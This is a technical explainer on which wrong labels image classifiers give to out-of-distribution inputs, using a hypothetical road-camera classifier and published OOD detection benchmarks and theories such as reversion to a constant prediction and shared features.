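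Even a high V doesn't show that the attribute causes the wrong label, as Albuquerque and colleagues acknowledge. B's night pedestrians might also be further away than its day pedestrians, and the distance might be the cause. A more direct test is to change only the attribute. AlgorithmWatch's *Google apologizes after its Vision AI produced racist results* describes how Google's image service labelled a picture of a dark-skinned hand holding a thermometer "gun". The service labelled the same picture "monocular" when the hand had a salmon-coloured overlay.

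That is good evidence that the overlay changed the label for this picture, but weak evidence about dark-skinned hands in general. Google said it had found objects mislabelled as firearms across a range of skin tones. Agathe Balayn, a researcher who tried several other images, thought the case might be an inaccuracy "without a statistical bias". Testing for a general bias would require making the same change to many pictures, in both directions, and counting how often the label "gun" appears or disappears.

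## Measuring which labels out-of-distribution inputs receive

B labels 700 of 1,000 animals "empty road", but that number depends on more than B. It also depends on which animals someone photographed, with what camera, and whether some of the pictures include a parked car. The following procedure separates most of these influences:

1. Choose several sources of OOD inputs. For each one, write down where the images came from, who or what selected them, and whether they are shifted or novel-class inputs.
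2. For novel-class sources, look at every image and remove those that contain an object from the label set, even in the background.
3. Record the label with the highest probability for every image. If the system can abstain, also record whether it did.
4. For shifted inputs, build a confusion matrix for each type and severity of shift. For novel-class inputs, build a table with a row for each source and a column for each label.
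5. State a baseline before the test and compare each row with it.

The measures for in-distribution errors also apply here, with five possible wrong labels instead of four. B's row for animals has an entropy of 1.44 bits out of a possible 2.32, an effective number of 2.7 labels, and a collision probability of 0.52, compared with 0.20 for an even spread. B's labels for animals are somewhat less concentrated than its wrong labels for pedestrians, with a normalised entropy of 0.62 compared with 0.52.

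| Baseline (P, C, V, S, E) | Divergence of B's animals (bits) |
|---|---|
| Even: 20, 20, 20, 20, 20% | 0.89 |
| Class frequency: 9, 9, 9, 9, 64% | 0.06 |
| B's errors on the test images: 16, 7, 13, 14, 50% | 0.20 |

The second baseline again uses the training data, where empty road is seven times as common as any other class. B's row is close to this baseline, though with 1,000 wrong labels even this small difference is statistically significant (chi-squared is 67, against a threshold of 9.5). Comparison with the third baseline shows that animals mostly receive the labels that B already overuses, although "empty road" rises from 50% to 70% and "sign" falls from 14% to 3%.

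### Labels with and without abstention

Suppose B abstains whenever its highest probability is below some threshold, and that it abstains on half of the animals:

| | P | C | V | S | E | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B abstains | 50 | 70 | 90 | 20 | 270 | 500 |
| B gives a label | 10 | 20 | 30 | 10 | 430 | 500 |

The threshold halves the number of wrong labels but raises the share that are "empty road" from 70% to 86%. An analyst who recorded only the labels before abstention would underestimate how concentrated the remaining errors are.

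*Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection on Imbalanced Data Distribution* (2024) reports that the labels of OOD images that detectors missed depended on how common each class was in the training data, while the labels of images they caught did not. As further evidence, the paper lists an average probability for each of ten classes among the caught images, and these values are nearly equal. But for one detector, Energy, they add up to 3.08. If they were the classifier's average output probabilities, they would add up to 1, so they are probably its average confidence on the images that received each label. Those averages could be nearly equal even if some labels were given to many more images than others.

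Confidence can also be higher on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones. In *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a set of tests with medical images, a classifier of surgical instruments had an average confidence in the label "Grasper" of 79.07% on familiar images and 94.04% on images from another dataset, EndoSeg18. A threshold between these values would tend to reject the familiar images and keep the unfamiliar ones. The averages do not show how many EndoSeg18 images received the label, so they are stronger evidence of misplaced confidence than of errors concentrated on one label.

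### Shifted inputs at each severity

A shifted input still has a correct label, so the confusion matrix keeps its diagonal, and the analyst can follow the wrong-label shares $q(j \mid i)$ from one severity to the next. Suppose we add artificial fog to the same 1,000 pedestrian images:

| Fog | Correct | C | V | S | E | "Empty road" share of errors | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
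| None | 950 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 40 | 80% | 1.04 |
| Light | 900 | 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 | 40% | 1.72 |
| Dense | 400 | 12 | 12 | 6 | 570 | 95% | 0.36 |

In light fog B makes twice as many errors, and they are much less concentrated. But it still labels 40 pedestrians "empty road", so the danger from that mistake has not changed. A report should therefore give the counts as well as the shares. Adding up the three rows would give 750 errors, 87% of them "empty road", and would hide the different pattern in light fog. The altered digits of Sikar and colleagues would need 120 separate matrices, one for each combination of disturbance and strength.

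Severity should increase only until people can no longer find the pedestrian. Beyond that point, a careful person would also answer "empty road", so the test would no longer measure anything particular to B.

Some shifts have no natural scale. *OoDAnalyzer* (2020), which presents a tool for exploring OOD images, describes an animal classifier that confused dogs with wolves. Many of the dogs it labelled as wolves were huskies, which were very rare in the training data. A husky is still a dog, so these are shifted inputs. Combining huskies with ordinary dogs in one row of a confusion matrix could hide the pattern, so huskies need their own row.

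### Novel-class inputs, source by source

For novel-class inputs, the source takes the place of the true class. Pooling the sources can hide concentration, even when all inputs from each source get the same label. Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 animals "empty road" and 1,000 pieces of debris, such as lost tyres, "vehicle". The pooled histogram is split evenly between the two labels. If there were five equally large sources and each got a different label, the pooled histogram would be as even as A's histogram for animals.

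Entropy lets us separate the two kinds of spread. If $L$ is the label and $S$ the source,

$$H(L) = I(S; L) + H(L \mid S).$$

$H(L)$ is the entropy of the pooled histogram. $H(L \mid S)$ is the average entropy of the rows, weighted by the number of images from each source. The mutual information $I(S; L)$ measures how much knowing the source reduces uncertainty about the label. For the animals and debris, the pooled entropy of 1 bit is all mutual information. Another classifier might label half of the images from each source "empty road" and half "vehicle". Its pooled histogram would be the same, but the mutual information would be 0 and the average row entropy 1 bit.

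Most classifiers will fall somewhere in between. Suppose B labels 1,000 images of debris as follows:

| Source | P | C | V | S | E | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 60 | 90 | 120 | 30 | 700 | 1.44 |
| Debris | 20 | 30 | 800 | 100 | 50 | 1.07 |
| Pooled | 80 | 120 | 920 | 130 | 750 | 1.73 |

The average row entropy is 1.25 bits, so the mutual information is 0.48 bits. If we subtract the entropies from the maximum of 2.32 bits, the same identity divides up the concentration:

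$$\underbrace{\log_2 5 - H(L \mid S)}_{1.07} = \underbrace{\log_2 5 - H(L)}_{0.59} + \underbrace{I(S; L)}_{0.48}.$$

On average, each row's entropy is 1.07 bits below that of an even spread. Of this, 0.59 bits comes from label attraction, meaning that some labels are more common than others in the pooled histogram. The other 0.48 bits comes from class association, meaning that the classifier labels animals and debris differently.

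The split depends on the mix of images. If animals outnumbered debris nine to one, the mutual information would fall from 0.48 to 0.18 bits, even though B would label each source as before. Giving every source equal weight avoids this. The split also depends on how finely we divide the sources. Separating deer from dogs and birds cannot raise the average row entropy, so it cannot lower the mutual information.

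As with confusion matrices, small samples inflate mutual information. For B's two sources and 2,000 images, chance adds only about 0.001 bits. With dozens of sources, a hundred images in each and 1,000 possible labels, it could add a lot. Shuffling the source names among the images and recalculating the mutual information estimates how much chance adds.

### Why average probabilities are no substitute

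Someone who has the classifier's probabilities might average them over the OOD images instead of counting labels. But suppose a classifier's output for every animal is

$$(0.21,\ 0.20,\ 0.20,\ 0.20,\ 0.19).$$

The classifier's probability distribution for one animal has an entropy of 2.321 bits, almost exactly the maximum of 2.322 for five labels, and the average over all animals is the same. But the first label, "pedestrian", always has the highest probability, so the label histogram has all 1,000 animals in one column and an entropy of 0.

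Another classifier might be completely certain about every animal, choosing "pedestrian" for 21% of them, "cyclist", "vehicle" and "sign" for 20% each, and "empty road" for 19%. Its average output would be the same, but its histogram would be nearly even. So the average doesn't show whether a classifier gives every animal the same label or spreads its labels almost evenly.

The label histogram matters most when a system acts on the label alone. A braking system connected to the first classifier would brake for all 1,000 animals. If the classifier can abstain, the individual probabilities matter too, because with any threshold above 0.21 the first classifier would abstain on every animal and the second on none.

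### What the standard benchmarks report

Researchers studying out-of-distribution (OOD) detection mostly test whether a score separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed a simple score, the highest softmax probability. They judged it mainly by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a random familiar input scores higher than a random unfamiliar one, so guessing gives 50%.

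Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a network on handwritten digits, and its average confidence on random noise was 91%. Using confidence to separate digits from noise gave an AUROC of 90%. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes, the average confidence on photographs of scenes was 72% and the AUROC was 95%. Hendrycks and Gimpel concluded that confidence is misleading by itself but still useful for telling familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones.

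None of these numbers depends on which label had the highest probability. The digit network could have labelled every noise image "8" or spread its labels evenly over the ten digits, with the same average confidence and AUROC. Hendrycks and Gimpel also scored each image by the divergence of its output from an even distribution, and the results were highly correlated with those for the highest probability. That divergence is calculated separately for each image, so it doesn't measure how labels are distributed across images either.

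Researchers now often add the false positive rate at 95% true positives (FPR@95). They set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar images, then count the share of OOD images that it also accepts. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, criticise the field for testing OOD detection separately from the detection of ordinary errors. Their metrics, DS-F1 and DS-AURC, use two scores, one for whether the input is familiar and one for whether the label is trustworthy. The system accepts an input only if both scores pass their thresholds. The risk among accepted inputs is then

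$$\frac{\text{accepted familiar inputs with a wrong label} + \text{accepted OOD inputs}}{\text{all accepted inputs}}.$$

This is a better summary of how often the whole system fails, but it still doesn't show which wrong labels the system gives. If A and B each accept all 5,000 test images and 500 animals, both have a risk of $(250 + 500)/5{,}500$, or 13.6%, even if B labels 430 of the animals "empty road" and A only 100.

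A poor AUROC can still prompt someone to check which labels the inputs received. For the surgical classifier on EndoSeg18, detection methods based on the classifier's outputs had an average AUROC of 33.71%, worse than guessing. *OpenMIBOOD* attributes this partly to the classifier's overconfident "Grasper" predictions.

Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, come closer to a source-by-label table. Their test set, NINCO, has 5,879 images in 64 classes that are absent from ImageNet. They recommend reporting results for every OOD class, and for some of the hardest ones they name the ImageNet class that networks tend to confuse it with:

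| OOD class | Share that the best detector wrongly accepts | Usual confusion |
|---|---|---|
| Galápagos fur seal | 98% | Sea lion |
| Cat-faced spider | 91% | Barn spider |
| Donut | 84% | Bagel |
| Chicken quesadilla | 73% | Burrito |
| Spaghetti bolognese | 69% | Carbonara |

Each of these classes has its own lookalike, which suggests class association more than label attraction. The same errors would look well spread across labels in a histogram pooled over all 64 classes. But these are among the hardest classes, and the easier ones may follow a different pattern.

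### How the choice of images limits the conclusion

Results for one OOD set often don't carry over to another. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) tested the image classifier EVA-02 with 21 detectors on 15 OOD sets. Even with the best detector for each set, FPR@95, the share of OOD inputs accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs, ranged from 1.2% on photographs of plants to 65.0% on the paper's own set. FPR@95 doesn't measure which wrong labels the inputs receive, but we have little reason to expect those labels to vary less between sets.

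The way images are selected can also affect which labels they receive. The 655 images in *Fi-ImageNet-1k* come from ImageNet's validation set, where people had accepted them under a wrong label. One image labelled "electric ray" shows a Denison barb, a small fish. Classifiers will probably tend to repeat such labels, because the images entered the dataset by resembling those classes. The older ImageNet-O consists of images that a ResNet-50 network classified with high confidence. A histogram of that network's labels on ImageNet-O would therefore show its most confident mistakes, not its behaviour on unfamiliar objects in general.

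The number of images in a source can also be misleading. The 655 images of Rozumnyi and colleagues cover 522 concepts, so a table with one row per concept would have one or two images in most rows. Bitterwolf and colleagues also provide 400 entirely black images, to imitate a broken camera. These can show whether a detector rejects a black picture, but they differ only in size and file format, so if all 400 receive the same label, that is closer to one observation than to 400.

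Contamination, meaning known objects in a supposedly unknown set, turns correct answers into apparent errors. Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected 400 random images from each of the OOD sets commonly used with ImageNet:

| OOD set | Share of images with an ImageNet object |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-easy | 53.4% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
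| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Sometimes an out-of-distribution class overlaps with a known one, as "hayfield" does with ImageNet's "hay". In other cases the picture contains a known object, such as an aeroplane in a photograph of the sky. On Species, more than 85% of the "false positives" of one strong detector contained a known object. This affects better classifiers more, because they recognise more of these objects.

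Contamination can make evenly spread labels look concentrated. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 animal photographs also show a parked car, and A labels 285 of these "vehicle". If A spreads the other 700 evenly across its labels, the share of "vehicle" rises from 20% to 42.5%, mostly because of correct answers.

Later work has confirmed the problem and handled it in different ways. *COSTARR* (2025) excludes sets with more than 20% contamination from its main results, which would rule out nine of the twelve sets that Bitterwolf and colleagues list. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) found people and dining tables in OOD sets for object detectors that had been trained to detect both classes. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a training mistake in which the makers of a benchmark call a class OOD but leave its images in the data used to fit the detector. This can reverse the scores of familiar and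 unfamiliar inputs.

Cleaning a set by hand does not remove all doubt. Rozumnyi and colleagues examined 2,597 validation images that Volkov and colleagues had not assigned to any ImageNet class. Two trained annotators judged each image, with a third joining them when they disagreed:

| Verdict | Images |
|---|---|
| Outside ImageNet's classes | 655 |
| Contains an ImageNet object | 962 |
| Undecided | 980 |

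The earlier estimate that 3.8% of validation images show nothing from ImageNet's classes is probably too high, since the first and last groups together make up only 3.3%. An analyst can calculate the histogram with and without the undecided images. It also helps to keep the tested classifier out of the cleaning. Bitterwolf and colleagues showed annotators a network's five most likely labels beside each image to remind them of the 1,000 classes. If those labels came from the tested classifier, annotators would more easily spot the objects it had recognised, and images with objects it had missed would stay in the set.

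Stricter selection leaves fewer doubtful images but also covers less. To build *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2024) removed classes that contain or belong to an ImageNet class, lookalikes such as viola and violin, and everything listed under "organism" in the underlying dictionary. The remaining 31,807 images therefore can't show how a classifier labels unfamiliar animals. *ICONIC-444* (2026) adds that neither NINCO nor ImageNet-OOD lets researchers control how fine the differences are between known and unknown classes.

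Pictures from a new source also tend to differ in style. Yang and colleagues built ImageNet-OOD from images in the same larger collection as ImageNet to keep such differences small. They found that modern detectors react more to a change in appearance than to a new class. When they zoomed in on a picture of an ostrich, the classifier still labelled it "ostrich", but the picture's rank fell by almost 40% under two of the detectors.

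B's animal photographs could have the same problem. If they came from a wildlife website, their angles and colours would be new to B as well, and B might have labelled them "empty road" for that reason. To check, we could collect photographs of pedestrians and vehicles from the same website. If B labels most of those "empty road" too, the style of the photographs is a more likely explanation than the animals in them.

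## Why out-of-distribution inputs collect in some labels

B labels 700 of the 1,000 animals "empty road" and 800 of the 1,000 pieces of debris "vehicle". To see how this could happen, consider the last layer of a typical network, which gives label $y$ the score

$$z_y(x) = w_y \cdot \phi(x) + b_y.$$

Here $\phi(x)$ is a list of features that the earlier layers compute from image $x$, $w_y$ holds the weight of each feature for label $y$, and $b_y$ is a constant that is the same for every image. An unfamiliar image may have features so weak that the constants decide its label, or it may have strong features that happen to suit one label. There is evidence for both, and they lead to different patterns of errors.

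### Reversion to a constant prediction

Kang and colleagues, who found that the constants tend to dominate on unfamiliar inputs, also proposed what the output should then be. They consider the best prediction that a network could make without seeing the input at all, which is the one that minimises the average training loss $L$:

$$f^* = \arg\min_f \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(f, y_i).$$

This is the optimal constant solution, $f^*$. Most classifiers learn by minimising cross-entropy, a loss that penalises low probabilities for the correct label. For these classifiers, $f^*$ matches the label frequencies in the training data. If the training data has seven images of empty road for every image of each of the four other classes, $f^*$ is 64% for "empty road" and 9% for each other label. The hypothesis is that outputs approach $f^*$ as inputs become less like the training data.

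To test this, Kang and colleagues needed to measure how unfamiliar a set of inputs is. They trained a simple classifier to tell the new inputs from the training inputs, and averaged the probability of "new" that it gave to the new ones. This OOD score is 0.5 if the two sets are indistinguishable and 1 if the classifier separates them perfectly. For the distance from $f^*$, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence between each output and $f^*$, averaged over the inputs:

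$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid x_i)\,\|\,f^*\big).$$

The divergence is computed for each output before averaging, so confident outputs that favor different labels can't be mistaken for cautious ones.

The experiments covered eight datasets, including corrupted CIFAR-10 images, sketches of ImageNet objects, clip art of household objects, skin lesions from patients in other countries, and product reviews by new users. Outputs were generally closer to $f^*$ when the OOD score was higher. For the product reviews, however, Kang and colleagues kept only the unfamiliar reviews that the model had misclassified, to make the shift larger. Models tend to be less confident on inputs they get wrong, so this selection alone could have moved the outputs towards $f^*$.

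The networks' features for unfamiliar images overlapped less with the directions the weights respond to, so the signal from the image shrank in the later layers and left mostly the constants. When Kang and colleagues set the features in one of the last layers to zero, the output was close to $f^*$.

A simpler explanation of the classifier results is that all the network's scores shrink to zero on unfamiliar inputs. CIFAR-10 has equally many images of each class, so $f^*$ is 10% for every label, which is also the output when every score is zero. To rule this out, Kang and colleagues also trained networks to predict a number together with its uncertainty. The predicted uncertainty grew on unfamiliar inputs, as expected if outputs revert to $f^*$, whereas shrinking outputs would have made it smaller. This is good evidence for reversion in general, but the classifier experiments show little about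 which label unfamiliar inputs will receive, because a classifier trained on equally common classes has no favoured label to revert to.

The mathematical argument applies to a much simpler kind of network. It has two labels, no constants, and units that replace negative values with zero (ReLU units), and it learns by gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Training of this kind favours weight matrices that respond to almost only one direction in each layer. If the features of an unfamiliar image miss that direction in any layer, the final output is close to zero. Kang and colleagues then add one constant $b$ to the last layer and show that

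$$b \propto \sum_k y_k,$$

where each label $y_k$ is $+1$ or $-1$ and the sum covers only the training examples closest to the boundary between the classes. The constant thus reflects the label frequencies only if these borderline examples have the same mix of labels as the full training set. If 90% of the training images showed empty roads but half of the borderline ones showed pedestrians, $b$ would be zero and the network would have no default label.

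Reversion also has exceptions. On adversarial images, which are altered to cause errors, a digit classifier's features grew larger and its outputs moved away from $f^*$. The same happened when a network that estimates people's ages from photographs received images with scattered bright and dark pixels. It guessed higher ages, perhaps because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit classifier also fits poorly, because its confidence on random noise averaged 91%, while reversion would have put each digit near 10%. They also observe that OOD inputs seldom produce outputs spread evenly across the classes.

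Finally, the main experiments all used shifted inputs. Applying the result to B's animals assumes that novel-class inputs behave similarly.

### How much of a difference in class frequency is needed

Reversion describes the probabilities, but the label depends only on which probability is highest. Suppose B's constants match the training frequencies, which puts "empty road" ahead of every other label by $\ln 7 = 1.95$. Suppose also that the features of a clear picture of a vehicle add 6 to the "vehicle" score and nothing to the others. The table shows the effect of weakening those features.

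| Strength of the features | Vehicle | Empty road | Label | Distance from $f^*$ (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 98% | 2% | Vehicle | 3.21 |
| 50% | 67% | 23% | Vehicle | 1.44 |
| 25% | 31% | 48% | Empty road | 0.27 |
| 0% | 9% | 64% | Empty road | 0 |

The label changes when the features fall to 32% of their normal strength, where both labels have a probability of 41%. As the features weaken further, the highest probability rises again, to 64%. If B abstained whenever its highest probability was below 50%, it would abstain on many images near this point but still label every image with no useful features "empty road".

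A small difference in frequency can also decide the label, but only when almost nothing is left of the image. If 21% of the training images showed pedestrians and 20% showed vehicles, "pedestrian" would start ahead by only 0.049. The vehicle's features would have to shrink below 1% of their normal strength before the label changed. At that point every image would be labelled "pedestrian", with a predicted probability of about 21%, as in the earlier example where the probabilities were nearly even and the label histogram was completely uneven.

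Complete reversion would not produce the close match between B's labels for animals and its training frequencies. It would make "empty road" the most probable label for every animal, so B would give that label to 100% of them instead of 70%. Either the features of many animals still influence the label somewhat, or something other than reversion explains the match.

### Choosing a cautious default

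If a network tends to give the same output whenever an input is very unfamiliar, its developers can try to make that output harmless. This isn't possible with ordinary classifiers trained with cross-entropy, because abstaining is never a correct answer during training.

Kang and colleagues instead trained networks to predict the reward for each possible action. A correct label earned 1 point, a wrong label cost 4, and abstaining earned 0. The network then chose the action with the highest predicted reward. If a class makes up a share $p_y$ of the training data, always choosing its label would earn on average

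$$p_y - 4(1 - p_y) = 5p_y - 4.$$

For CIFAR-10, with ten equally common classes, that is −3.5 for every label, so a network that reverts to these averages will abstain.

Kang and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 and three other image datasets. On familiar images, the reward-based networks and standard classifiers received similar rewards. As the images became less familiar, the reward-based networks abstained more often and increasingly outscored the standard classifiers, which almost never abstained. The researchers claim that the choice of loss determines what a network does on unfamiliar inputs, but not that their method is the best way to abstain.

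With B's training data, "empty road" would have a default reward of about −0.8, so B would still abstain. But if more than 80% of the training images showed empty roads, the default reward for that label would be positive, and B would label unrecognisable images "empty road" instead of abstaining. In general, a penalty of $c$ for wrong labels makes abstention the default only if no class makes up more than $c/(1+c)$ of the training data. If 90% of a camera's training images showed empty roads, the penalty would have to be more than 9.

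### Class imbalance and the images that detectors miss

Common classes also affect which OOD images get past a detector. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection on Imbalanced Data Distribution* tested three existing OOD detection methods, all of which train with additional images from outside the label set. It used ResNet-18 networks trained on a version of CIFAR-10 in which the most common class has 100 times as many images as the rarest. The OOD test images came from six other collections, including textures, house numbers and photographs of places. The detectors tended to reject familiar images from rare classes and to miss OOD images that the networks labelled as common classes.

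The detector could produce this pattern by itself, even without reversion. Suppose a classifier labels 500 OOD images "empty road" and another 500 "cyclist". If cyclists are rare in the training data, the classifier may seldom be confident about them, so the detector might accept 20% of the images labelled "empty road" but only 2% of those labelled "cyclist". It would then miss 100 images labelled "empty road" and 10 labelled "cyclist". About 91% of the missed images would be labelled "empty road", although the classifier used both labels equally often.

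For the error counts in the paper's appendix, the researchers set the threshold so that each detector caught 95% of OOD images. The labels the classifier gave the caught images reportedly didn't follow class frequency. That is surprising if reversion is the main cause, because reversion should be strongest for images on which the network is least confident. The additional training images may explain the result. One of the three methods, outlier exposure, trains a network to give even probabilities on such images, so even probabilities replace the label frequencies as the default output.

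The paper's correction starts from the detector's estimate that an image is familiar, $P(\text{familiar} \mid x)$, and multiplies it by

$$\beta(x) = \sum_y \gamma_y(x)\,\frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y)},$$

where $p(y \mid x)$ is the classifier's probability for label $y$, $p(y)$ is the share of that class in the training data, and $\gamma_y(x)$ is a factor that the network learns. If all $K$ classes are equally common and every $\gamma_y(x)$ is $1/K$, then $\beta(x)$ is 1 and nothing changes.

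Suppose B's detector gives two images a 40% probability of being familiar, and every $\gamma_y(x)$ is $1/5$. The first image shows an animal, and B gives it a 90% probability of "empty road", with the other 10% spread over the remaining labels. Its $\beta$ is 0.50, so the corrected estimate is 20%. The second shows a cyclist, and B gives it 90% for "cyclist" and 10% for "empty road". Its $\beta$ is 2.01, so the corrected estimate is 80%. The correction lowers the estimated probability of being familiar for images that B assigns to common classes and raises it for images assigned to rare ones. The researchers build the correction into the training loss, so the finished detector doesn't have to calculate $\beta$.

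PASCL and COCL in the table are earlier methods for unbalanced data, to which the researchers added their correction:

| Training data | Method | AUROC, before and after | FPR@95, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, unbalanced | PASCL | 91.0%, 92.9% | 33.4%, 28.7% |
| CIFAR-10, unbalanced | COCL | 93.3%, 93.6% | 30.9%, 28.5% |
| ImageNet, unbalanced | PASCL | 68.0%, 74.7% | 87.5%, 74.4% |
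| ImageNet, unbalanced | COCL | 73.9%, 75.8% | 76.4%, 75.0% |

The correction also reduced the number of OOD images accepted as common classes, though the researchers say that it didn't fully solve the problem.

These improvements support the theory less than they seem to. With a simple detector on CIFAR-10, correcting with a constant $\gamma_y$ lowered the AUROC from 90.1% to 89.8%. The AUROC rose to 92.2% only when the network could learn a different $\gamma_y$ for each label and image. Class frequencies alone therefore don't account for most of the gain, and some of it may come from the flexibility of the learned factor.

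### Features that familiar and unfamiliar classes share

Class frequency can't explain why B labels debris "vehicle", since vehicles make up only 9% of its training images. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) offer another explanation for such errors in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. A classifier learns features that separate its own classes, so one trained only on cats and dogs need not learn how an aeroplane differs from both. If an aeroplane has some of the features that distinguish cats from dogs, the classifier can label it "cat" or "dog" with high confidence.

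With two labels, the probability of "cat" depends only on the difference $d$ between the two scores:

$$p(\text{cat} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}.$$

Suppose the classifier relies on pointed ears to recognise cats, and the wing tips activate the same feature strongly enough to make $d$ equal to 5. The probability of "cat" is then 99.3%, even if the rest of the picture barely resembles a cat. Lost tyres could affect B in the same way if it recognises vehicles partly by their wheels.

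Li and colleagues trained a small network on three CIFAR-10 classes, aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and then showed it dogs. The dogs' features largely overlapped with the cats'. A detector that measures distance from the training features had an AUROC of 0.537 on the dogs, barely better than guessing. The paper doesn't list the labels the dogs received, but the network probably labelled most of them "cat" because the features were so similar.

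Networks trained on ImageNet have the same problem with some unfamiliar images. Detectors based on the network's confidence did about as well as guessing on pictures of striped textures, because the network was as confident about the stripes as about familiar objects. Across 14 networks and several OOD sets, when such detectors accepted 95% of familiar images, they also accepted more than 60% of OOD images on average.

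A better detector can't remove all of this error. Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and OOD images, an advantage no real detector would have. On difficult OOD sets, it still couldn't fully separate the two. A very large network trained on internet images reduced the remaining error (one minus the AUROC) only to a little over 5%.

Giving the classifier an extra label for "anything else" doesn't necessarily help either. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with pictures of cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". The network then gave bottles and cans the extra label, but it often failed to give it to hamsters and mice, which are more like a porcupine than a cup or a skyscraper.

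Outlier exposure has a similar limitation, and it can make a classifier worse at recognising shifted inputs. A CIFAR-10 network trained this way detected most kinds of novel-class images better than an ordinary one, but its accuracy on shifted images was more than 10% lower. This would be a serious drawback in a road camera, which should still label a pedestrian in fog as "pedestrian".

These experiments are convincing evidence that unfamiliar images can have familiar features and receive confident labels. They are less direct evidence that those labels concentrate in a few classes, because Li and colleagues mostly measured whether detectors accepted the images, not how many images received each label. Shared features lead to concentration only if many images from a source have the same misleading feature. Images of varied objects could activate the features of many classes, and the network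 would then confidently give them many different labels.

### Comparing reversion with shared features

Reversion and shared features can both occur in the same network, but they predict different results:

| | Reversion | Shared features |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured label | The one with the largest constant, usually the most common class | The one whose features the images happen to have |
| Different OOD sources | Same favoured label | Often different labels |
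| Confidence | Approaches the label's share of the training data | Can be close to 100% |
| Equally common classes | Nearly even probabilities, with the label decided by small remaining differences | Labels can still be concentrated and confident |

Recent results with networks trained on CIFAR-10 are better explained by shared features than by reversion. *Generative Cross-Entropy* (Zhan, Zhou and Shen, 2026) tested such networks on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, after training each kind of network five times from different random starting points. With ordinary cross-entropy, some of the five networks gave highly confident labels to digits that look nothing like any CIFAR-10 class. The average AUROC was 88.4%, with a standard deviation of 3.4 points between runs. Because CIFAR-10 is balanced, complete reversion would have made the networks very unconfident on all the digits.

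Zhan and colleagues propose a loss that divides the probability of the correct label by the sum of that label's probabilities over a batch of training images. With this loss, the AUROC rose to 94.9% and the standard deviation fell to 1.3. They explain that under their loss a network can't be equally confident about every image in a batch, which makes confident answers harder on uniformly unfamiliar images. But the training batches contained only familiar images, so it isn't obvious why the effect would carry over to house numbers. The Brier loss, an older alternative, uses squared errors and doesn't compare images within a batch, yet it reached 93.8% with a standard deviation of 0.5.

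Evidence from inside networks is more favourable to reversion. Khaitan and Banerjee (2026), in *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, look at individual connections between neurons. They multiply each connection's weight by the activity passing through it, and count the connection as significant if the result is large relative to the neuron's total input. For each class they record how often each connection is significant, then compare classes using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The averages over pairs of classes were much lower on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions of ImageNet objects:

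| Network | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.365 | 0.064 | −83% |
| ResNet50 | 0.227 | 0.078 | −66% |
| ViT-B/32 | 0.121 | 0.034 | −72% |

We would expect this if unfamiliar images produced a less distinct signal in the network. Some of the drop may instead come from the choice of classes, since ImageNet-R includes only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and those might be closer together to begin with.

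Khaitan and Banerjee also found that more connections were significant on ImageNet-R, and suggest that some neurons become abnormally active. This could be compatible with the shrinking features that Kang and colleagues found on the same images, although the two findings seem to conflict. A connection counts as significant relative to the neuron's total input. If the contributions to a neuron cancel out more often on unfamiliar images, its total input shrinks and more connections count as significant.

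Neither result shows which label unfamiliar images receive. House numbers could get confident labels that differ in every run, and classes could move closer together without any of them becoming the default. To find out why B labels animals "empty road", we could first look at its confidence. Probabilities around 64% would suggest reversion, while probabilities near 100% would suggest that B has detected features of an empty road. The second explanation is quite plausible, since a photograph of a distant deer is mostly road. We could also cut out the animals and paste them onto plain grey backgrounds. B should then use the label "empty road" less often if it had been responding to the road, but about as often as before if the features had been too weak to matter.

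### Preferences that exist before training

A network can favour a label before it has seen any training data. Francazi, Lucchi and Baity-Jesi (2023), in *Initial Guessing Bias*, gave pictures of cats and dogs to small untrained networks. One design usually labelled about half of the pictures "cat" and half "dog". Another usually gave nearly all of them the same label, which varied with the random initial weights. The constants $b_y$ were all zero, so they couldn't have caused the preference.

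The cause is that random weights give each label a different average score. Whether this matters depends on how much the scores also vary from image to image. Francazi and colleagues compare the two with the ratio

$$R = \frac{\text{variance of a label's average score between random starts}}{\text{variance of its score between images}}.$$

For very wide networks with two labels, they show that both kinds of variation follow normal distributions. From their formulas, the share of images that receive the first label is

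$$G = \Phi\big(z\sqrt{R}\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $z$ is a random number from a standard normal distribution, drawn once for each network. For a network with $z = 1$, the first label gets 54% of the images if $R$ is 0.01, 84% if $R$ is 1, and 99.9% if $R$ is 9.

The ratio depends on the design. The preference appears when the average output of the hidden units isn't zero, as with ReLU units, which never give negative outputs. It also appears when the inputs aren't centred on zero. Max pooling, which keeps only the largest of several neighbouring values, can cause or strengthen it. Additional layers strengthen an existing preference but can't create one. Francazi and colleagues found the same effect in several modern kinds of network, and in a pre-trained network with new, untrained final layers.

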